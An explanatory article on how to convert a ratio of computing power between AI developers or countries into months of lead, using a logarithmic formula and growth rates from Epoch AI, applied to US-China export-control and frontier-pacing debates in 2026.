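# Converting a compute ratio into months of AI lead

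## Why compute ratios are turned into months

Comparisons of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) between countries or companies usually rest on two kinds of number, a ratio of computing power (or "compute") and a lead in time. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, the China analyst Dan Wang put the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, and US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. He did not connect the two figures, but many people who write about AI policy assume that having seven times the compute translates into a definite number of months of lead.

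The number of months a compute ratio converts to depends on how fast compute grows and on which quantity is growing. Analysts disagree about which quantity that is, often without noticing.

### Training compute and frontier models

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model predicts text or solves problems well, and each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

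The frontier is the group of most capable models at a given date. Only a few companies build frontier models; Wang lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the American side. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies have increased each term of the product above by running more chips in parallel, running them for longer, and buying better ones.

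Analysts care about what a model can do, but they measure compute because the two have tended to rise together. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute. Compute is also easier to compare between countries because it has a standard unit, the FLOP, while capability has none. Outsiders can estimate a country's compute from chip sales and electricity bills, even before anyone has trained the models that will run on it.

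Training compute is a loose proxy for ability, however. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of ability. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that technique have gained 6 points a year. Steady fivefold growth in training compute does not explain such a jump, so something else must have contributed.

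Compute ratios can also be imprecise about whose compute they count and what it is used for. Wang's sevenfold ratio covers capacity, meaning all the relevant chips in a country, most of which are not training a frontier model at any given moment. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six, and those totals combine research, training and running finished models for customers. RAND points out that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with far less total compute can therefore still carry out a large training run, but it will have less left for experiments and for serving users.

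### Reading a ratio as a stretch of time

Suppose a leader's training compute grows fivefold every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 5, 25 and then 125. If a follower has 25 units in the fourth year, the leader has five times as much and is one year ahead, because it had 25 units the year before. If the follower has only 5 units, the ratio is 25 and the lead is two years. At this growth rate, a ratio of five means a one-year lead whatever the date.

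A compute ratio corresponds to a fixed length of time only if compute grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period. If the leader instead added 10 units a year, a twofold ratio would mean a lead of one year when the leader had 20 units and the follower 10, but ten years when they had 200 and 100.

Ratios such as seven or ten fall between the yearly steps, so converting them requires logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is one OOM larger than a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so fivefold annual growth is 0.7 OOM a year, which is the same as doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI publishes this growth rate in all three forms. The usual conversion divides the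 logarithm of the compute ratio by the logarithm of the annual growth factor, which gives the lead in years.

By this reasoning, a country with five times the compute should be a year ahead. But in a scenario of AI development through 2028 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States has five times China's compute and leads by only three to six months. The group's *Why America Wins* explains that both countries spread their chips over many companies, while the strength of a model depends on the compute in a single project. In the scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in one national project, and the largest American project has 15 to 20%. The ratio between the two projects is therefore 1.5 to 2, which converts to a lead of about three to 5.2 months at fivefold annual growth. The forecast thus agrees fairly well with the arithmetic when the ratio compares projects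 rather than countries. The group did not present its three to six months as the result of this calculation, and the agreement may be partly luck.

Researchers also keep finding better training methods, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. The factor by which this requirement falls each year is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference date. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

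A leader with ten times the follower's compute is more than a year ahead at the raw growth rate of fivefold a year, but less than a year ahead at the effective rate of fifteenfold a year. The raw rate is used to calculate how long ago the leader had as little compute as the follower has now. The effective rate is meant to estimate how long ago the leader had models as good as the follower's, which requires an assumption about whether the follower has the leader's newer methods. The AI Futures Project expects methods to leak quickly through published papers, conversations with released models and researchers who change employers.

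Writers who quote a lead seldom say which growth rate they assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of about one to two years, without showing a derivation. That range fits fivefold annual growth but not fifteenfold, even though, according to the same post, most algorithmic advances in one country soon reach the other.

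### Export controls

The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the main argument for this is that it keeps the compute ratio high. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected the capability gap to widen as the controls took hold. Estimating how much the gap would widen requires converting the compute ratio into months of lead.

The dispute over selling Nvidia's B30A chip to China illustrates the stakes. The chip reportedly offers half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Approving the B30A would cut that to less than four times, a fall of roughly eightfold. If the ratio between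 the two countries' training runs fell by as much, the United States would lose more than a year of lead if training compute grows fivefold a year, and less than a year if it grows fifteenfold. This is a big assumption, because the chips a country acquires in one year are only part of its stock, and a training run uses only some of that stock.

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the effect of the policy as a whole in months. It put American frontier systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and named two channels that keep the gap small. Chinese laboratories get access to restricted chips by smuggling them or using them remotely in foreign data centers, and they practice distillation, which here means harvesting a rival model's answers on a large scale to train their own. If the United States and its allies close both channels, Anthropic writes, "it may be possible to lock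 in a 12-24 month lead". In its scenario where they do, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, while in the scenario where they don't, Chinese models trail by a few months.

Anthropic asserts the lead of 12 to 24 months without calculating it from compute. The paper cites an outside study's estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, but it does not convert that ratio into time. If compute grows fivefold a year, an 11-fold advantage equals a lead of between one and two years, which is within Anthropic's range. The same advantage equals less than a year at the effective rate of 15-fold a year, which puts it below the range.

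Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute should compound, because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Dividing one logarithm by another to get months doesn't account for this feedback. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access it wants to restrict, so its figure is best read as one party's estimate.

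### Whether a leader can afford to slow down

The same conversion can be used to estimate how much time safety rules would take off a lead, though the assumed growth rate hardly matters when the added cost is small. The Astral Codex Ten post estimates that the American safety bills under discussion in 2025 would add 1 to 2% to the cost of a training run, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. Compute that grows fivefold a year makes up 2% in less than a week, and compute that grows fifteenfold a year does so in about three days.

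Since September 2026 the proposals have been larger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But a year's delay that China did not match would use up the whole of a seven-month lead, the average lag of Chinese models that TIME reported from Epoch AI's data. It would use up half of a two-year one. (Both sums assume that China could keep up its pace with less to copy from, which is doubtful.)

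Opinion divided along these lines within days. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would benefit China. Hal Brands argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that Washington would have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Beijing showed no interest at first, and its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, thought this position might well change as Chinese companies find dangerous behavior in their own models. By November, Amodei (2026) still supported both talks with China and firm export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which makes sense if the compute ratio is what makes the delay possible.

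Parrack (2026) makes the most direct appeal to compute in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought. He argues that the American lead appears large enough to allow pacing, because the real advantage is a "multiyear lead on compute", about nine to one, rather than the lead of a few months in research and development. Part of his argument does not depend on a head start. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, and could use that speed to recover ground it had given up. He also warns that any lead is illusory if China can steal the finished models.

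The word "multiyear" implies a growth rate. A ninefold ratio is worth two years or more only if compute grows no faster than threefold a year, because two years of threefold growth is ninefold growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate a ninefold ratio exceeds two years, so Parrack's phrase may well be right about chips. But frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a ninefold ratio between two training runs would be worth less than a year and a half.

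## The formula: the log of the ratio divided by the log of annual growth

Suppose a leader's training compute has grown by the factor g every year, and a follower today has 1/R of the leader's compute. The lead, T, is the number of years one has to go back to find the leader with the amount the follower has now. Each year back in time divides the leader's compute by g, so going back T years divides it by g<sup>T</sup>. The follower's compute is the leader's present compute divided by R. The two amounts are therefore equal when

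g<sup>T</sup> = R

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives T × ln g = ln R, and dividing by ln g leaves

T = ln R / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which has base e (about 2.718). For a tenfold ratio and fivefold annual growth, ln 10 is 2.303 and ln 5 is 1.609, so the lead T is 1.43 years, or 17.2 months. If compute grows only fourfold a year, ln 4 is 1.386 and the lead is 1.66 years, or 19.9 months. Slower growth means a longer lead because the leader needed more time to grow from the follower's level to its own. In an analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the summary of recent growth. At those rates, a tenfold ratio corresponds to a lead of 17 to 20 months.

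The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it divides both logarithms by the same constant, which cancels. In base 10, for example, log 10 is 1 and log 5 is 0.699, and 1 divided by 0.699 is again 1.43. Base 10 is convenient when the growth rate is given in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, since the lead in years is then the OOMs in the ratio divided by the OOMs per year.

A ratio R and a lead of T years together imply an annual growth factor, g = R<sup>1/T</sup>. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of tenfold a year if the lead is one year and about 3.2-fold a year if it is two.

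### Counting doublings

The base-2 logarithm of R is the number of doublings in the ratio, and the lead is that number times the time compute takes to double. A tenfold ratio is 3.32 doublings. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 5.17 months, so the lead is 3.32 × 5.17, or 17.2 months. At fourfold growth it doubles every six months, so the lead can be worked out without a calculator as 3.3 × 6, or about 20 months.

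Every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months, whatever the ratio was before.

| Compute ratio (R) | Lead at g = 5 | Lead at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 | 12.0 months | 13.9 months |
| 10 | 17.2 months | 19.9 months |
| 20 | 22.3 months | 25.9 months |
| 100 | 34.3 months | 39.9 months |

A hundredfold compute ratio gives only twice the lead of a tenfold ratio, because it is one tenfold ratio on top of another. Extending a large lead therefore takes a lot of compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute has to double its compute to gain 5.2 months, and double it again to gain another 5.2. The follower can take back 5.2 months by doubling its own compute, which means adding only a tenth as much as the leader added in its first doubling.

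### Three common mistakes

Some people mistakenly divide R by g directly. For the tenfold ratio, this gives 10 / 5 = 2 years, or 24 months, instead of 17.2. The mistake is easy to miss because it happens to give the right answer, one year, when R is 5. But for a hundredfold ratio it gives a lead of 20 years instead of just under three, and it puts two rivals with identical compute each 2.4 months ahead of the other.

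Another mistake is to use a percentage growth rate as if it were a factor. A quantity that grows by 100% doubles, so the factor is one plus the percentage divided by 100, and fivefold growth is an increase of 400%. The error is larger at lower growth rates. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, which is an increase of 150%. Someone who turns 150% into a factor of 1.5 will convert a tenfold ratio into 5.7 years instead of the correct 2.5. The investor's rule of thumb that doubling time is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate works for growth of a few percent, but for 400% it gives 2.1 months, less than half the true figure.

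Mixing monthly and yearly rates causes similar errors. Growth compounds, so the monthly factor is the twelfth root of the yearly one. Fivefold growth a year is a factor of 1.144 a month, or 14.4%. Dividing the 400% annual increase by 12 instead gives 33% a month, which compounds to almost 32-fold a year and shrinks the calculated lead from 17.2 months to 8. The answer is in the time unit of the growth factor, so using the monthly factor of 1.144 gives 17.2 months directly.

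### What has to be true for the formula to work

The derivation has three premises.

- Compute grows exponentially. If it doesn't, there is no single g to put in the denominator.
- Both parties grow at the same rate. If they don't, the ratio itself keeps changing, and a lead calculated today will be wrong next year.
- The follower retraces the leader's path, getting the same results from the same compute. If it doesn't, T still measures the lag in compute but no longer the lag in what the models can do.

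Historical data support exponential growth in compute reasonably well. Epoch AI compared a simple exponential with curves that allow a change in growth rate, a sudden jump, or accelerating growth. For notable AI models, none of the alternatives fit reliably better. For frontier models, a curve with a slowdown around 2018 fit better. Compute for those models grew about fourfold a year after the slowdown, though the estimate depends on which models are included.

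GPT-3 and GPT-4 offer a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 67 times as much. The formula gives a gap of 31 months at fivefold annual growth and 36 months at fourfold, and the actual gap was about 34 months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the growth rates were estimated partly from these same models. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, which give gaps of 43 and 26 months.

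Training compute may not keep growing at a steady rate. Since 2020, developers have lengthened frontier training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, a limit that runs would reach around 2027 on current trends. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers compensated by adding chips faster.

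Equal growth is a less reliable assumption, even among American companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is not the same as training compute, but these rates illustrate how much unequal growth matters. If a leader started with ten times a follower's compute and grew threefold a year while the follower grew fourfold, the follower would catch up in eight years. If the rates were swapped, the follower would never catch up, and the ratio would exceed 13 after a year.

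Whether compute grows at the same rate in both countries may depend on policy. Astral Codex Ten gives America ten times as much compute as China in 2025. The Institute for Progress projected that, without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China in 2026. American compute would then grow faster than Chinese compute, and the overall ratio would rise above ten. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the same projection has America adding only ten times as much, so the ratio would stay at ten and the premise of equal growth would hold.

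There is good reason to doubt that followers retrace the leader's path. In an April 2026 article on labs with little compute, Epoch AI points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, by using its compute more efficiently. A follower can also use methods that did not exist when the leader was at the same level of compute. Correcting for this means deciding whether algorithmic progress belongs in the denominator alongside g.

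### Three meanings of a lead

People who say that a leader is 17 months ahead may mean any of three things:

- The leader was at the follower's present level 17 months ago.
- The follower needs 17 months to reach the leader's present level.
- The leader could stand still for 17 months before the follower matched it.

The derivation above proves only the statement about the past, which depends on how fast the leader has grown. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level depends on the follower's future growth, not on the leader's past growth. How long the leader could pause before the follower caught up depends on how fast the follower would grow during the pause, which may differ from how fast it grows while the leader is also growing.

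All three come to 17.2 months for a tenfold ratio if both parties keep growing fivefold a year and a halt by the leader changes nothing for the follower. Otherwise they come apart:

| Case, with R = 10 today | Leader was at follower's level | Follower reaches leader's present level | Follower matches a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow 5× a year throughout | 17.2 months ago | in 17.2 months | in 17.2 months |
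| Both grew 5× a year, but grow 3.6× from now on | 17.2 months ago | in 21.6 months | in 21.6 months |
| Leader grows 5× a year, follower 4× | 17.2 months ago | in 19.9 months | in 19.9 months |
| Both grow 5× a year, but a halt cuts the follower to 3× | 17.2 months ago | in 17.2 months | in 25.2 months |

Measured gaps between models are usually backward-looking. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2026, a commenter noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and that an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first passed that score on April 23. This six-month lag doesn't imply that a Chinese company will match the best American model of October by the following April, or that American companies could safely stop until then.

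The commenter was replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), which had drawn this kind of conclusion from the present gap: American laboratories could slow down for a month or so without risking their lead over China. The distinction hardly matters for a single month, which is short on any of the three readings, but it matters a good deal for the pauses of six months or a year that people have proposed since.

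### What happens to the gap if the leader slows down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a LessWrong post of December 1, 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present gap is the wrong figure for deciding whether to slow down. They consider a case where no deal with China is possible and American companies pace themselves anyway. The decision then depends on whether China would catch up in the meantime, so they propose asking, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?"

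Their reason is that Chinese capabilities come partly from domestic compute, talent and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models to help with research. A follower that owes much of its progress to the leader will slow down when the leader does, as in the last row of the table above. Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable.

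The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that the raw American lead in capabilities is about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If China now advances as fast as the United States, these figures imply that a halt would slow it to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed, because it would need 12 months to cover ground that took the Americans four to eight. By these estimates, the United States would still be ahead after a nine-month halt, although the backward-looking measure implies that it would have lost its lead.

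The group does not show how it arrived at its figure of one year, and the true figure could be lower for two reasons. First, American companies that stop improving their models would presumably keep selling their existing ones. Chinese companies could keep distilling those until they had roughly caught up, so the lack of newer American models would slow them mainly after that. Second, smuggled chips also count as American-derived, but a pause in research would not stop the smuggling.

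*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that if Chinese progress really follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow progress worldwide, without a treaty. It adds that companies could slow the public release of new capabilities more than their internal work, which would deprive followers of material while preserving the lead. The essay concedes that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and that Chinese laboratories have pioneered techniques that American ones now use. It proposes measuring what share of each new non-American model derives from the public capabilities of American ones. Without that measurement, nobody can say with much confidence how much a follower would slow.

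A leader need not stop altogether, either. Parrack defines pacing as running research and development below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. If the leader's training compute grows by a smaller factor h while the follower's keeps growing by g, the ratio shrinks by a factor of g / h each year, and the follower draws level after

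ln R / (ln g − ln h)

years. With a tenfold ratio and a follower growing fivefold a year, a leader that slows to twofold growth stays ahead in compute for 30 months, against 17.2 if it stops completely. Should the leader's slower pace also hold the follower to fourfold growth, the lead would last 40 months.

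## Choosing the compute ratio and a growth rate that measures the same thing

The formula measures how long ago the leader had as much of something as the follower has now, so the growth rate in the denominator has to be for that same thing. A ratio between training runs goes with growth in training runs, a ratio between chip stocks with growth in chip stocks, and a ratio between budgets with growth in budgets. Any other pairing still produces a number of months, but it doesn't measure a real lag.

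Single chips illustrate the rule well because the answer can be checked independently. In a text for the Hudson Institute, Feith puts Nvidia's leading AI chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of the chips behind frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.41 a year, which would put Huawei 4.7 to 6.1 years behind. Feith adds that Huawei's latest chip, three months after it went on sale in 2026, still fell short of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The actual lag was therefore about four years or more, not far from the calculated range. Using the fivefold annual growth of training compute instead would have given 12 to 16 months.

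A mismatched growth rate is harder to notice when comparing whole countries, because the right and wrong rates both give plausible leads. If American companies use 8.1 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, the lead is about 27 months at 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate for the computing power of newly sold chips. The mismatched rate, fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs, gives about 16 months. Switching from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth lengthens the calculated lead by 76%, whatever the compute ratio.

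### What the published ratios count

The figure of 8.1 comes from Pilz and Khan, who compared American and Chinese compute in several ways for the Institute for Progress in late 2026.

| What the ratio compares | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 11 |
| Capacity by the home country of the user | 8.1 |
| Average of the top five developers | 10 (80% interval 6 to 18) |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.2 |
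| OpenAI and ByteDance's Seed | about 5 |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | about 51 |

Installed capacity is the computing power of the chips located in each country. Counting by user assigns each chip to the home country of whoever runs work on it, so a Chinese company that rents a data center in Malaysia adds to the Chinese total. Such rentals probably account for most of the difference between the ratios of 11 and 8.1. The count by user is the better guide to what Chinese companies can train, while installed capacity is closer to what a government could control in a crisis.

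Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. It often limits how fast a finished model can answer, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The ratio of 6.2 is therefore more relevant to serving customers than to training. China does better on memory bandwidth, probably in part because of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under export rules. Epoch AI's sales data count an H20 as only 0.15 of an H100 because they compare chips by arithmetic speed, although the H20 moves data slightly faster.

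Finding a growth rate for that ratio is harder. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The faster rate comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips. A ratio of 6.2 converts to a lead of 14 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. Neither rate measures growth in memory bandwidth alone, so there is no properly matched conversion for the ratio yet.

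Other national estimates are mostly a little lower than Pilz and Khan's 11. The AI Futures Project gave the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. Dan Wang, in work for the Hoover Institution, put the ratio at seven, and Parrack put it at nine. If chip stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, a ratio of 11 gives a lead ten months longer than a ratio of five.

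### From countries to developers

No country trains a model with all its chips, so a lead between models depends on what individual developers have. A national ratio becomes a developer ratio once one knows how much of each country's compute the two developers use:

developer ratio = national ratio × (leader's share of its country's compute / follower's share of its country's compute)

Pilz and Khan estimate that Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has a fifth of OpenAI's compute. With a national ratio of 8.1, Seed's share of Chinese compute is about 1.6 times OpenAI's share of American compute, while DeepSeek's share is less than a sixth of OpenAI's. If OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold a year, it matched Seed's current compute 14 months ago and DeepSeek's 34 months ago.

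The average for the top five developers hides this difference. Its 80% interval of 6 to 18 converts to 16 to 25 months at fourfold growth, which excludes both the Seed and DeepSeek figures. To measure how closely China follows, the relevant developer is the one with the best models, which may not be the one with the most compute. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks despite having the larger compute gap of the two.

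The ratio between two developers' total compute can differ from the ratio between their training runs, because developers also use compute for experiments and for serving customers. The two ratios are equal if both developers put the same fraction of their compute into their largest run. If the follower puts in 30% and the leader 15%, a tenfold developer ratio becomes a fivefold training ratio, and the lead at fivefold annual growth drops from 17 months to 12.

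### How Epoch AI measures growth in training compute

The usual growth rate for training runs comes from a regression. Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. For its 2024 analysis, it counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of that line, the logarithm of the annual growth factor, is the denominator in the conversion formula.

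Training compute for frontier models released between 2010 and May 2024 grew an estimated 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. This narrow interval depends on assuming a constant growth rate, so it doesn't reflect the slowdown around 2018. The estimate for the years after the slowdown is 4.2-fold a year, but it excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems whose developers spent most of the training compute on simulating games. Including them raises the curve before 2018 and lowers the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year. A tenfold compute ratio then converts to a lead of 23 months instead of 19.

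Language models need separate treatment. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, and at that rate a tenfold ratio would correspond to only about a year. But much of that growth came from language models catching up, because the early ones used little compute compared with the largest AI systems of the time. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed around mid-2020, near the release of GPT-3, to about 5.0-fold a year, with a wide 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

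The formula strictly requires the leader's own growth rate, and a field-wide trend is only a substitute. Epoch AI also fitted trends to individual companies. Training compute for the top models grew about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, over periods that began between 2012 and 2017. The field-wide trend looks like an acceptable substitute, although the uncertainty interval for OpenAI's growth ran from threefold to tenfold a year.

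The 2024 summary of four to five times a year was based on these results. Epoch AI's current rate of five times a year comes from the trend among the top five language models, whose training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The two figures agree, since compute growing fivefold a year takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold. A summary of Epoch AI's main findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the rate, so a tenfold ratio between training runs corresponds to 15 to 20 months.

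The rate is less current than the dashboard's date suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models, whose developers don't release them for download, are limited after early 2025. The same newsletter offers an indirect check. From the electrical power OpenAI disclosed for its data centers, Epoch AI estimated that the company had computing power equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a little over fourfold growth a year. This covers everything OpenAI does with its chips, so its largest training runs could have grown faster or slower.

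### Why training runs have outgrown the machines

Epoch AI estimated that, for models since 2018, the number of chips used in training grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

The product of the three rates is 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models. Developers disclose different facts about different models, so each rate comes from a somewhat different sample. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. The researchers left out a possible fourth factor, how fully developers use their chips' capacity, because they had estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates suggested an improvement of about 10% a year.

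More and faster chips together increase the machine's computing power about 2.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from running it for longer. Epoch AI found nearly the same rate in a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year.

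A ratio between two machines should therefore be paired with growth of about 2.5 times a year, and a ratio between two training runs with growth of about 5 times a year. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center known. That ratio of 14 converts to about 35 months at the growth rate of leading supercomputers. The growth rate of training runs would give 20 months, but it doesn't fit a ratio between data centers. A company with the smaller machine could train on it three times as long, and the ratio between the training runs would then be less than five.

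### Budgets

Spending on compute is easier to observe than compute itself, at least when companies publish their accounts or reporters obtain them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. On this basis, Epoch AI reports fourfold annual growth for Anthropic, against threefold for OpenAI.

A dollar buys more compute each year, so budgets grow more slowly than the compute they pay for. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. It also estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, while their compute grows fivefold. If one company's training budget is ten times another's, 3.5-fold growth implies that the leader had the follower's budget 22 months ago. Using the growth rate of compute instead would give 17 months, without accounting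 for the smaller amount of compute the older budget bought.

Prices can also differ between the two sides, so the spending ratio may not equal the compute ratio. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls made compute around 60% more expensive for them. If American companies paid the normal price, they spent about four times as much and got about 6.4 times as much compute.

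For the running example of a tenfold ratio, the choice of quantity makes a difference of more than a year:

| Quantity | Annual growth | Lead for a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | 5× | 17.2 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | 19.9 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 19.9 months |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5× | 22.1 months |
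| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 25.2 months |
| World stock of AI chips, latest year | 2.6× | 28.9 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 30.2 months |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 30.2 months |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. A company can be 17 months ahead in training runs and 29 months ahead in chips at the same time.

### Quarterly sales and the installed stock

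The 2.5-fold figure for chips, from Juniewicz and You at Epoch AI in October 2026, measures growth in the computing power sold each quarter. National ratios such as 8.1 or 11 compare the total computing power each country has accumulated. Sales growth only approximates growth in that total, and the two can differ for years after sales growth speeds up or slows down.

Suppose companies buy 1 unit of compute in the first year and 6 in the second, and that sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 and 37.5. The stock at the end of each year is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units. It grows sevenfold in the second year, 3.1-fold in the third and 2.7-fold in the fourth, only gradually approaching the 2.5-fold growth of sales. Real sales grew similarly, roughly sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

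Measured growth of the stock has declined in the same way. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total available capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its May 2026 newsletter reported that the stock tripled in 2025, and the November figure was 2.6-fold over the latest year. Of these rates, 2.6 best matches a national ratio in late 2026. It converts the 8.1-fold ratio into 26 months and the 11-fold ratio into 30. Sales growth would have given 27 and 31, so using it as a stand-in currently introduces only a small error, though the error would have been larger two years earlier.

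However, the 26 months before late 2026 extend into 2024, when the stock was growing faster than it is now. Applying a single recent rate to the whole period therefore makes the lead slightly too long. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the latest year and threefold per year before that, the 8.1-fold ratio corresponds to a lead of about 24 months.

The stock estimate comes from sales. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how Epoch AI converts every chip into H100 equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, and adds them up. The total includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. This delay doesn't affect the ratio between the two countries'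 stocks if it is equally long in both and both stocks grow at the same rate.

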